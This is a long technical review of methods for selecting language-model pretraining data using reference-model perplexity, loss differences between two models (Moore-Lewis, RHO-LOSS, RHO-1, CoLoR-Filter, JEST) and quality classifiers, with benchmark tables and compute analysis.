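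They tested the method on the Pile, most of which comes from curated sources, and on Dolma, which is mostly web text. They measured accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks, rescaled so that 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is a perfect score. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter models, with half of the data kept in each filtered version:

| Data kept | Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
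| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The lowest-perplexity half was the worst choice on both datasets. The middle half worked best on Dolma, which agrees with Marion and colleagues' finding on Common Crawl, but it did slightly worse than no filtering on the Pile. Under the theory of hard examples, one possible reason is that the Pile is more curated and should therefore have less noise among its highest-perplexity examples. Ankner and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

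With 3-billion-parameter target models, the best filter raised the average score from 18.63 to 20.67 on the Pile and from 19.20 to 19.79 on Dolma. But scores on symbolic problems such as arithmetic and logic fell from 4.88 to 2.91 on the Pile and from 4.40 to 3.30 on Dolma, and the filters had removed much of the code and scientific text.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered Pile matched the final accuracy of one trained on unfiltered data in 1.45 times fewer steps. On Dolma, it took 1.14 times fewer steps. Training the small reference model and scoring twice as much text as the target model needs would add roughly 5% to the compute for the 3-billion-parameter run, by the usual rules of thumb for counting operations.

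Ankner and colleagues then trained the 1-billion-parameter models five times longer, on 130 billion tokens. They had expected filtering to help more, because a model that trains for longer makes more use of each improvement in the data. The gain stayed about the same on the Pile, going from 1.89 points to 1.74, but shrank on Dolma from 1.51 to 0.84. Two datasets are too few to establish a trend, but the Dolma result gives some support to the argument that filtering matters less at very large amounts of compute.

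They also limited the supply of text so that the models had to repeat it. Filtering out half the text still helped when the unfiltered model went through its data twice and the filtered model went through its data four times. With more repetition than that, the advantage disappeared. A developer who is already short of text therefore has less reason to discard half of it.

### Worse at predicting the pool, better at answering questions

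The filtered models that answered questions better were also worse at predicting ordinary text from the original datasets:

| Dataset | Held-out perplexity, unfiltered | Held-out perplexity, filtered | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | 7.83 | 8.51 | 13.73 | 15.62 |
| Dolma | 13.53 | 14.33 | 13.84 | 15.35 |

Perplexity rose by 9% on the Pile and 6% on Dolma. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because the held-out text still has the original mix and the filtered model was trained on less of some parts of that mix. The expected loss on held-out text is H(q) + KL(q‖p), where q is the pool's distribution and p is the target model's. Filtering moves p away from q, which raises the loss even if the remaining text is better.

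In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at where filtering does damage. Their filter represents each document as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and removes near-duplicates and the most typical documents, without using a loss. In their main experiment, filtering raised the average accuracy of a 6.7-billion-parameter model by 2%, but models trained on the filtered data generally got worse at predicting text from web crawls.

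The web pages in the test sets were unusually similar to pages in the training set. Filtering worsened predictions most on the pages that the unfiltered model had predicted best, which were in crowded regions of the data where the filter had removed the most documents. But the filtered models got better at predicting a collection of questions and instructions with their answers. Lower perplexity on that collection went with higher accuracy on benchmark tasks, while lower perplexity on web text tended slightly to go with lower accuracy.

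A study that measures only held-out perplexity can reject a useful filter or exaggerate the differences between parts of the perplexity ranking. *DataMan* (2025) reports a test perplexity of 10.75 for a model trained on a uniform random sample, 11.34 for one trained on the highest-perplexity text and 16.04 for one trained on the lowest. The last model had seen little difficult text, which contributes most to the average loss. The low-perplexity selection may well have been the worst, but its test perplexity would have been high even if the model had learned many useful facts from it.

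The same problem affects the main result of Marion and colleagues. Their middle selection improved perplexity even though filtering tends to make this measure worse, which counts in the selection's favour. But the improvement was under 1%, while Ankner and colleagues found perplexity 6% to 9% worse in models that were better at answering questions. A difference of 1% is therefore weak evidence of which model would be more useful.

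Marion and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models on six language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Their published scores average 64.3% accuracy for the unfiltered model, 64.4% for the model trained on the middle 30% of the data by perplexity, and 64.4% for the model trained on a random 30%. The model trained on the middle 30% by EL2N has the highest average, 65.9%, even though EL2N filtering never beat the unfiltered data on perplexity. Scores on some of these tasks vary a lot between runs, but they don't show that the perplexity filter was better than random selection.

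The case against keeping the lowest-perplexity text is stronger, because Ankner and colleagues confirmed it on benchmark tasks. It applies to reference models trained on the pool, which give their lowest losses to common and repetitive text. A model trained on Wikipedia ranks text differently. In Muennighoff and colleagues' benchmark tests, training on the text such a model predicted best did no worse than training on text from the middle of its ranking. Marion and colleagues tested their Wikipedia-trained reference model only on held-out perplexity, so their result doesn't refute that finding.

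### Forecasting models and other recent tests

Li, Song and Wang applied the same idea to models that forecast time series, such as temperatures or traffic. Each training example is a stretch of past values followed by the future values the model has to predict. The pool held 4.64 million series from more than 100 datasets. The reference model was an existing general-purpose forecaster, usually from the same family as the target model, rather than one trained on a small trusted seed.

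The researchers ranked the examples by the reference model's loss within each source dataset and kept the central part of each ranking. They then trained three kinds of forecaster from scratch and tested them on 91 forecasting tasks. The table gives the forecasters' average error relative to a simple seasonal forecast, so lower is better.

| Target model | All data | Random 40% | Central 40% | Random 80% | Central 80% |
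|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.796 | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.777 |
| Moirai | 1.017 | 1.026 | 1.050 | 1.022 | 1.005 |
| TimesFM | 0.813 | 0.833 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.804 |

Dropping the easiest and hardest 10% improved all three models by 1% to 2%, but stricter filtering did not. Keeping the central 60% of examples was better than keeping a random 60% for every model, but worse than using all the data. For Moirai, keeping the central 40% was worse than keeping a random 40%. These results support trimming the ends of the ranking more than keeping only a narrow middle.

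Li, Song and Wang also compared the central part with the easiest and hardest parts, using TimesFM as both reference and target model on five other datasets. When they kept 40% of the data, the easiest and hardest parts each did worse than a random selection on all five datasets. When they kept 80%, the central part had the lowest squared error on all five.

Ranking examples within each source worked better than ranking the whole pool at once, which can almost eliminate a source whose examples are all easy or all hard. The reference model's difficulty ranking also had to be similar to the target model's. Small and large models from the same family produced almost identical rankings, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The correlation between TimesFM and a small Moirai model was only 0.25, and selecting Moirai's training data with TimesFM gave slightly worse results than training on all the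 data.

Other recent work gives less support for keeping examples of medium difficulty. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares the perplexity of code samples with estimates of how much each sample helps a model on particular programming tasks. The scoring model was CodeLLM-CP100B, a code model. On several tasks, samples of medium perplexity had the lowest estimated benefit, and those at both ends had more. On one task, the estimated benefit rose steadily with perplexity, and on another it rose and then slowly fell. The differences were tiny throughout, and the study concludes that perplexity is a poor way to find helpful code. Its influence estimates are weaker evidence than training a model on each part of the ranking.

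Some researchers avoid choosing a fixed band. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method by Sow and colleagues that keeps all the examples but gives more weight to those with a higher loss as training proceeds, and reports that this sped up learning and improved the final model. *PPL-Factory* (2026) adapts perplexity selection to the task and to the amount of data the developer can use. In fine-tuning experiments, it beat selection by a fixed perplexity rule and by EL2N. This fits the results of Ankner and colleagues, where the best part of the ranking changed from one dataset to the next.

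A developer may not need a reference model to find documents of middling difficulty. Seo and colleagues score a document by the average and spread of its tokens' frequencies in the corpus. Models trained on data selected by their filter had a higher average score on 20 benchmarks than models trained on perplexity-filtered data, and the filtering took less than a thousandth of the time.

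## The case for comparing two models' losses

A seed model's loss on a text depends both on how much the text differs from the seed set and on how hard the text would be for any model to predict. A filter that uses this loss alone can therefore rank a page of repeated dashes above a good textbook.

The remedy is to score each text with a second model, usually one trained on ordinary text from the pool, and subtract one loss from the other. Unpredictable text has a high loss under both models, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of its difficulty. The difference measures how much better the seed model predicts the text than the second model does, and the developer keeps the texts where this advantage is largest.

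### What the subtraction removes

The total loss on a text x is the sum of its tokens' losses, without dividing by the number of tokens. It equals −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. If G is the general model and S is the seed model, then

total loss under G − total loss under S = log [P_S(x) / P_G(x)]

The score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the seed model to its probability under the general model. A quality classifier estimates the same ratio in a different way. Some papers subtract in the opposite order and keep the lowest scores, which selects the same texts.

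Since a model's average loss on a type of text is H(q) + KL(q‖p), subtracting the seed model's average from the general model's gives

KL(q‖p_G) − KL(q‖p_S)

Subtracting one model's loss from the other's cancels the entropy H(q), but the two remaining KL terms also reflect each model's shortcomings. If the general model is much larger than the seed model, it will predict nearly everything better, and the difference in loss will partly reflect which texts need a larger model. Developers therefore try to make the two models as alike as possible apart from the seed data.

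Here are four texts with invented losses, in nats per token:

| Text | General model | Seed model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Random strings | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Textbook page | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Story in dialect | 3.2 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

To keep only one text, a filter based on absolute loss would select the boilerplate, while one based on the difference between the two models' losses would select the textbook page. The page's tokens are on average about 2.2 (e^0.8) times as probable under the seed model as under the other model.

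The dialect story now ranks last, below even the random strings, although it ranked above them on the seed model's loss alone. The general model's loss is only slightly higher on the story than on the textbook. The story scores badly because the seed set contains little writing like it, and subtracting a general model's loss doesn't correct for that. If the seed set had included dialect fiction, the same story could have come first. How heavily real filters penalise dialect has to be measured.

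### The original test

Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, proposed this score for systems such as machine translation, where developers had some text from the right domain and far more from elsewhere. They imagined that the pool contains a hidden portion drawn from the same distribution as the seed set. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sentence s belongs to that portion is

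P(s | seed) × (the portion's share of the pool) / P(s | pool)

The share is the same for every sentence, so ranking by the probability ratio puts the likeliest members of the hidden portion first.

In practice, Moore and Lewis use the loss per word instead of the total. In a sample of 1,000 news sentences, the total log ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length. Most news is a little less probable under the seed model, and this deficit adds up word by word, so the shortest sentences get the best scores. Selecting by the total was not significantly better than choosing at random. Dividing the log ratio by sentence length brought the correlation to 0.04.

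Moore and Lewis used 48 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings as their seed set and selected from Gigaword, 3.4 billion tokens of news text. They trained one model on the seed set and a general model on a random sample of Gigaword about as large, giving both the same vocabulary. They then trained 4-gram target models on different selections from Gigaword and measured each model's perplexity on later parliamentary proceedings.

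| Selection method | Share of pool kept at its best | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 135 |
| Seed model's loss alone | 36% | 124 |
| Effect of removing each sentence | 21% | 111 |
| Loss difference | under 7% | 101 |

The third method, from earlier work by Klakow, removes each sentence in turn from a word-frequency model of the pool and measures how the model's fit to the seed set changes.

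Moore and Lewis directly compared filtering by absolute loss with filtering by loss difference, using the same seed model for both. Filtering by loss difference did better with less than a fifth of the data. But they measured only how well the target model predicted more text like the seed data, and they called the study preliminary because they had not yet shown that the method improved a translation system.

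*Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) proposes an improvement on the Moore-Lewis method. Its abstract, reprinted in Ohio State University's *Clippers 10/13*, calls the original method effective and cheap but criticizes it for treating the seed set and the pool as opposite ends of a single spectrum. If both came from the same distribution, every sentence would score zero and the method could not rank them.

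### Comparing with the model in training

The general model doesn't have to stay fixed. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, replace it with the target model itself, as it stands at that point in training. Their method, RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection), scores an example as

current target model's loss − holdout model's loss

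The holdout model is usually a small one trained on data held out from the pool. At each training step, the method draws ten times as many examples as it needs and trains on the highest-scoring 10%.

An example that the target model has already learned has a low loss under that model, so it scores low. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both models, so it also scores low. RHO-LOSS thus skips easy examples for the same reason as researchers who favour hard ones, but it can also avoid the mislabelled examples that those researchers often select.

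Mindermann and colleagues derive the score from a more direct goal, which is to find the example e that would most improve predictions of the held-out data H. Training on every candidate to find out would cost too much. If D is the data the model has learned from so far, Bayes' rule gives

log P(H | D, e) − log P(H | D) = log P(e | D, H) − log P(e | D)

The left side measures how much learning e would help the model predict H. The right side measures how much learning H would help it predict e, which is a difference between two losses on e. Computing this difference exactly would require a second model that keeps learning from both D and H. Mindermann and colleagues instead use a small model that learns only from H and then stays fixed. On handwritten digits, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with those from the most exact version they could run, so the shortcut changes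 the ranking considerably.

They also tested each half of the score separately. The table gives the final accuracy of image classifiers.

| Dataset | Random choice | Highest current loss | Lowest holdout-model loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 48% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 60% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomised | 85% | 28% | 62% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 43% | 61% |
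| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomised | 50% | 4% | 43% | 60% |

Choosing the examples with the highest loss under the target model did very badly once some labels were wrong. Choosing the examples with the lowest loss under the holdout model did much worse than random choice in all five tests, because nothing stopped the target model from training repeatedly on what it already knew. Choosing by the difference between the two losses did better than using either loss alone in every test.

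Clothing-1M, a million clothing photographs from the web with unreliable labels, is the closest of these datasets to an uncurated pool. One standard network needed 30 passes through it to reach 69% accuracy when training examples were chosen at random, but only 2 with RHO-LOSS. Across five kinds of network, RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer training steps.

Compute fell by a smaller factor, 2.7, including the holdout model's training. Scoring an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so scoring ten examples for each one used adds more than three training steps' worth of compute to each step.

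The holdout model learned from a tenth of the same noisy photographs, rather than from a trusted seed set, and reached only 62% accuracy. These results are good evidence for subtracting a second loss, but they don't show whether a trusted seed set would help. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that training the holdout model on unbiased data might correct biases in the pool, but they did not try this. When they changed CIFAR-100 so that a fifth of the classes supplied 80% of the images, RHO-LOSS chose images from the rarer classes somewhat less often than random selection did.

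### Choosing tokens instead of documents

Lin and colleagues' *RHO-1* uses the same subtraction with a real seed set and applies it to single tokens:

score(token) = log P_reference(token | earlier tokens) − log P_target(token | earlier tokens)

Lin and colleagues first studied ordinary training. While TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages, they tracked its loss on about 320,000 other tokens. The loss fell markedly for only 26% of these tokens. It stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. *ssToken* (2025), a later paper on token selection, describes the score's aim as favouring tokens that the model can learn over those it has mastered or that remain noisy.

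If a page mixes a proof with advertising, a developer who scores individual tokens doesn't have to keep or drop the whole page. Only the chosen tokens count towards the target model's loss, but the model still processes the others as context, so skipping them saves little computation. Lin and colleagues' smaller model processed about 15 billion training tokens, but they list 9 billion because they count only the selected ones.

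TinyLlama averaged 38.1% across nine mathematics benchmarks after selective training, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the web pages. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 66.2% with selective training and 55.8% with ordinary training. On two of the benchmarks, the selective runs reached the ordinary runs' accuracy five to ten times faster. The selectively trained Mistral came close to DeepSeekMath, a model of the same size that had trained on 500 billion tokens and averaged 68.4%.

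Much of this gain probably came from the seed set. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the mathematical web pages and selected tokens by its loss, its uncertainty or both. The average over six benchmarks rose by only 1.5 to 3.3 points. The scoring rule also changed, so the smaller gain may not be due entirely to the change in training data, but the difference is large. The seed set also contains GPT-written material that is much closer to a mathematics test than a web page is, and the ordinary runs in the main comparison had no access to it, even indirectly. A developer deciding whether to use the method would also want to know how well a model does when trained on the seed set along with the web pages.

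Lin and colleagues also tried selective training on a broader mix of 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They trained the reference model on 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets, including collections of instructions and answers. Selective training improved the average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8%, with gains of more than 10% in code and mathematics.

In the mathematical runs, loss rose significantly on the tokens the filter left out, much as filtering whole documents makes a model worse at predicting the documents removed.

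### Two fixed models

Scoring throughout training is slow, because the target model has to evaluate each batch before it can learn from it. Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, return to two fixed models, as in Moore and Lewis's design, but make them closer relatives. They train a base model on a random sample of the pool, then make a copy and train the copy a little further on the target data. The score is

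log P(x | tuned copy) − log P(x | base model)

Both models have the same size, design and early training, so the difference between their losses comes mostly from the target data. A developer can also score the whole pool in advance on as many machines as are available.

Both models in the experiments had 150 million parameters. The base model was trained on 3.1 billion tokens of C4, and the pool was all of C4. One set of target data was 25 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. The other was 7.4 million tokens of questions with correct answers from the training sections of eight benchmarks. The tests used other questions from the same benchmarks.

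Brandfonbrener and colleagues used this pair of small models to select data for a 1.2-billion-parameter target model. The target model matched one trained on 25 billion random tokens while using 25 times less data when the goal was predicting books, and 11 times less when the goal was benchmark accuracy.

They also tested what the subtraction adds by training 150-million-parameter target models on 3.1 billion tokens each. The filters kept one text in 16.

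| Selection for the eight benchmarks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 46.3% |
| Tuned copy's loss alone | 46.0% |
| RHO-LOSS, adapted to the target data | 46.1% |
| The same, with a pretrained reference model | 48.5% |
| CoLoR-Filter | 49.1% |
| Random, with eight times as much data | 47.1% |

Selecting data by the tuned copy's loss alone worked no better than choosing at random. Subtracting the base model's loss from it gave the best result in the table, better than training on eight times as much random data. But the copy had learned mostly from ordinary web text before its short training on the target data, so its loss reflects both how difficult a text is and how closely it resembles the target data. A model trained only on a seed set, like those in CCNet, might have done better than the copy did without the subtraction.

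The filter had access to benchmark questions and the random runs did not, which could have made the comparison unfair. To check, Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave every finished model some further training on the target data. At 150 million parameters, the filtered model then averaged 54.3%, compared with 51.8% for the same amount of random data and 53.9% for eight times as much. At 1.2 billion parameters, the filtered model scored 60.8% after 2.6 billion tokens, and the model trained on random data scored 61.6% after 25 billion. The filter still saved a great deal of data, but it no longer gave the larger model an advantage in accuracy.

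The highest-scoring texts for the book target included a passage on fishing in very old English, with spellings such as "morow" and "fysshes". It scored well because Project Gutenberg has similar books, though most web filters would probably discard it. Pages of broken characters scored worst by a wide margin. In the invented example, the two models' losses on random strings cancelled to zero. Here the tuned copy had become much worse than the base model at predicting broken characters, so the losses did not fully cancel, and this helped the filter.

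Most of C4 had a negative score, since further training on books makes a model worse at predicting web pages. Even a passage of dialogue from the top-scoring 3% was a little less probable under the tuned copy. A developer who kept only texts with a positive score would have kept almost nothing, so the cutoff has to be relative to the other texts' scores.

The filter scores each text separately, so it can select many similar ones. To limit this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues rely on C4 having been deduplicated beforehand. They also tried updating both models as the selection grew, which should in theory favour variety, but training became unstable and the result was worse than with random selection.

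### Images and their captions

In 2024, Talfan Evans and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced JEST (joint example selection) for models that learn from images and captions. Such a model has to match each image in a batch with its own caption. A photograph of a terrier is easy to match if the other captions describe cars and harder if they describe other dogs. The loss on one pair therefore depends on the other pairs in the batch.

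JEST scores batches instead of single pairs, subtracting a reference model's loss on a batch from the loss of the model in training. It builds each batch in stages, taking into account the pairs it has already chosen. The reference model was trained on a small, carefully curated set, so it serves as a seed model.

Evans and colleagues reported outperforming the leading models of the time with up to 13 times fewer training iterations and 10 times less compute. They reduced the compute needed for scoring by using an approximation of the model. They also described using the reference model to steer selection towards the curated set as essential to the result, which fits the evidence from *RHO-1* that the choice of seed data matters at least as much as the formula.

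### Does it save anything once scoring is paid for?

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, argue that many reported savings come from unfair comparisons. Researchers often count training steps even though one method's steps take longer. They also tend to compare models partway through training. Developers usually lower the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) towards the end of a run, and a model reaches its best performance only then. A method can look faster just because the model it is compared with hasn't reached that stage.

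To avoid both problems, Kaddour and colleagues gave each method a fixed amount of computing time on a standard machine and set the learning rate to finish falling when the time ran out. They trained a BERT-like language model with 120 million parameters on C4 and tested it on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language-understanding tasks.

| Test and method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
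| GLUE, ordinary training | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| GLUE, RHO-LOSS | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 |
| SuperGLUE, ordinary training | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| SuperGLUE, RHO-LOSS | 57.6 | 57.8 | 58.7 |

Several of these gaps are within the variation between runs, but RHO-LOSS was clearly behind on GLUE after six hours and never clearly ahead. It also failed to improve the loss on held-out text from any of three training collections. Even when Kaddour and colleagues ignored the time spent on scoring, ordinary training did as well on the downstream tasks, so faster scoring would not have made RHO-LOSS the better method in this setting.

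One reply is that the setting was wrong for a loss difference. RHO-LOSS as designed draws its held-out data from the same distribution as the pool, so the second model adds no outside information about which text is better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found much the same when they used C4 itself as the target. CoLoR-Filter did not improve on random selection, and RHO-LOSS improved on it slightly, but the gain was far too small to justify the compute. This also supports the objection in *Cynical Selection* that the difference measures little when seed and pool are alike. RHO-LOSS did work on photographs with held-out data of the same kind, perhaps because there were more examples to skip, such as wrongly labeled and repeated images.

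Scoring costs also depend on the design. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, a 2023 paper, gives the number of operations for RHO-LOSS over T training steps as proportional to

T × [C₁ × (B + b) + C₂ × B]

where B is the size of the large batch, b is the size of the selected one, and C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running the target model and the small model on one example. The large target model has to process all of B, so a bigger target makes selection more expensive. CoLoR-Filter scores with two small models only. If it keeps one text in τ, and the target model costs L times as much to run as a scoring model, then scoring costs

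2τ / 3L

times as much as training on the selected text. The 2 is for the two scoring models, and the 3 is there because a training step takes about three times the work of a prediction.

For the 1.2-billion-parameter target, L was 5.5, so keeping one text in 16 meant that scoring took almost twice as much compute as training. Even so, matching the random run took about a fifth of its compute for books and less than 40% for the benchmarks, with everything included. If the target model took 100 times as much compute to run as the scoring models, scoring at the same strictness would add only about 11% to the compute used for training. A developer who trains several models on the same selection needs to score the texts only once. The comparison also avoids the learning-rate problem, because the random run had finished training.

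A strict filter can run out of pool before it runs out of compute. C4 has about 175 billion tokens, and these are the average benchmark scores of the 1.2-billion-parameter models that used it up:

| Share of texts kept | Training tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 25 billion | 53.1% |
| 1 in 7 | 25 billion | 56.5% |
| 1 in 16 | 10 billion | 57.6% |
| 1 in 32 | 5 billion | 55.8% |
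| 1 in 64 | 2.5 billion | 54.6% |

The model trained on the best sixteenth of the data did better than the one trained on the best seventh, despite using less than half as many tokens. Keeping less than a sixteenth reduced training further but lowered accuracy.

### Newer versions and comparisons

A recent variant needs only one model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, measure the target model's loss on an example twice, once normally and once with trusted examples in its prompt:

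score = loss without the trusted examples − loss with them

A language model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, so the second loss stands in for the loss of a model trained on the trusted set. It also stays current as the target model learns, whereas a fixed reference model gradually becomes a worse guide. The method gives each example in a batch a weight between 0 and 1, based on where its score falls between the batch's lowest and highest scores, rather than discarding any examples outright.

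The paper reports consistent improvements in fine-tuning, both on ordinary instruction data and on data recording which of two answers people prefer, but notes limitations when the model learns from its own changing output. At least part of the trusted set has to fit in a prompt, so the method suits fine-tuning on a narrow task better than sorting a web crawl with a seed set the size of Wikipedia.

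*Adaptive Data Selection for Text Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 ways of choosing training data for small text classifiers. Its version of RHO-LOSS used a seed model as the reference, trained only on a few hundred trusted examples. Four of the eight tasks used pools with some labels deliberately corrupted, and the other four tested transfer from Amazon reviews of one kind of product to reviews of another. Each method kept 20% of the pool. The scores are average F1.

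| Task | Trained on trusted set only | Random 20% | RHO-LOSS 20% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 67.2 | 68.8 | 75.6 | 83.0 |
| Sentence polarity | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 43.6 | 49.4 | 57.0 | 59.7 |
| AG News | 66.9 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 87.3 |
| Amazon reviews (four tasks) | 75.1 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| All eight tasks | 67.6 | 71.1 | 73.4 | 77.8 |

The loss difference beat random selection on average and in most rows, but on AG News it was almost ten points worse. AG News is also the task where training on the trusted set alone fell furthest behind training on a random fifth of the pool. A seed model that weak may not help much in identifying which examples are worth learning, though one bad result can't establish this. The best method, which compares the gradients of pool examples and trusted examples and checks labels against similar trusted texts,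 averaged 75.4. No filter matched training on the whole pool, so in these tests selection was only worthwhile for someone who couldn't train on all of it.

Other researchers let a model learn the score instead of specifying a formula for it. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small score model that gives each text a weight. A second small model, the proxy, trains for several steps on the weighted texts. The method then measures the proxy's loss on a validation set and adjusts the score model in the direction that would have lowered that loss. The validation set was LAMBADA, a collection of passages whose last word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. It acts as a seed set because it defines what the score rewards.

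All the models in *BLISS* start from random weights. Hao and colleagues argue that when a filter relies on a model someone else trained, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from selection and how much from that model. The criticism applies to *RHO-1*, which used GPT-written seed data, but not to *CoLoR-Filter*, which also trained its scoring models from scratch.

They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens, first on random text from C4 and then on the best-scoring 20%. The model averaged 47.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for random selection throughout and 47.5% for MATES, an earlier method that estimates the effect of a single training step. With standard errors of about 1.3 points, the lead over MATES could easily be chance. The model reached MATES's final performance 1.7 times faster, and selecting the data added about 11% to the training compute.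 When they reused the selected data for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the lead over MATES grew to 1.4 points after 15 billion tokens. They did not run RHO-LOSS or CoLoR-Filter, so it remains unclear whether a learned score is better than simply subtracting one model's loss from another's.

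## The case for training a classifier on the seed instead

A developer can also use a seed set to train a quality classifier, then keep the pool items it rates most likely to have come from that set. Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as the most effective type of filter in practice, and note that the developers of GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM used it.

One reason to train a classifier is that it takes less compute to run. A reference model has to predict every token of a page, while a classifier makes one prediction about the whole page and can be very simple. The popular fastText classifier uses only the words and short word sequences a page contains. Seo and colleagues filtered a corpus with fastText in 3.6 hours, compared with 216 GPU-hours for filtering by perplexity.

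A classifier learns from the pool as well as the seed. Its training data includes thousands of examples of text such as comment sections and product listings, so it can learn which words identify them. A seed model trained on Wikipedia has no such examples, and can give this text a high loss only because it is unfamiliar.

### The comparison in DataComp-LM

Li and colleagues compared several filters on the same pool, after hand-written rules and deduplication had removed much of the junk. For each filter, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens of the filtered data. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, where 0 is the same as guessing and 100 is the maximum.

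| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the rules | 27.5 |
| Pages from the most linked-to sites | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| Classifier using text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether a page is useful | 28.6 |
| Lowest perplexity | 29.0 |
| Seed model's confidence in its top few guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The perplexity filter used a 154-million-parameter seed model trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers. It improved the score by 1.5 points, and the fastText classifier improved it by 2.7. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly measure how much scores vary between runs, so the 1.2-point gap between the filters is uncertain.

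The two filters also had different seed sets. Half of the classifier's seed examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers. The other half were questions and popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues tested how much the seed mattered by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on the 10% of pages ranked highest by classifiers with different seeds.

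| Classifier's seed set | Score |
|---|---|
| Instructions and simple explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |
| No classifier | 38.3 |

Classifiers trained on the three conventional seed sets gave worse results than no classifier. The best seed set beat Wikipedia by 5.3 points, a much larger gap than the one between the classifier and the perplexity filter. We therefore can't tell from the first comparison whether a classifier makes better use of a given seed set than a seed model does. If anything, the conventional seeds seem to have worked better with perplexity, although the models in the two experiments differed in size and the filters may have had different cutoffs.

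Results from Li and colleagues show that a classifier that takes little compute can be very useful if its seed set is well chosen. At a higher learning rate, filtering with the classifier raised the larger model's average score from 39.7 to 44.1. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, rose from 25.5%, about what guessing would give, to 38.3%. In a longer training run, deleting the MMLU questions and answer options they detected in the data did not lower accuracy.

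### Later comparisons

*Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same pool to train 1-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens. The models averaged 28.1 across seven tasks when trained on randomly selected data, 29.1 with a low-perplexity filter modelled on CCNet, and 31.2 with Li and colleagues' released classifier. But this comparison has the same problem, since a CCNet-style filter is trained on Wikipedia, while the classifier was trained on instructions and explanations.

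Seo and colleagues found partly the opposite on Dolma. With a 1.5-billion-parameter target model, keeping the middle half of the data by perplexity scored 8.22, compared with 7.09 for a fastText classifier and 5.78 without filtering. With a 137-million-parameter target, the classifier was slightly ahead, 5.39 to 5.26. Their reference model was trained on a random part of the pool, so its loss mostly measured difficulty. With the larger target, perplexity filtering's advantage came mainly from commonsense reasoning and world knowledge, while the classifier was well ahead on symbolic problems, 11.93 to 7.91.

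Only one comparison here trains a loss filter and a classifier on the same seed set, and it comes from vision. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Madappally Jose and colleagues (2023) filtered a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. Their seed set was Conceptual 12M, a cleaner collection of about 12 million pairs. They trained two classifiers to tell seed images from pool images. They also trained a model called M3AE on the seed set to reconstruct images and captions with parts missing, and kept the pairs with low reconstruction loss, reasoning that these were similar to the seed.

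They also tried CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, and kept the pairs whose image and caption it rated most similar. In each case, they trained a new CLIP model on the remaining pairs and tested it on ImageNet and on a set of 38 tasks that includes ImageNet.

| Filter | ImageNet accuracy | Average score on 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Image classifier | 20.3% | 25.7% |
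| Image classifier using OpenAI's CLIP features | 21.8% | 27.6% |
| M3AE reconstruction loss | 23.7% | 29.7% |
| CLIP similarity | 28.9% | 33.5% |

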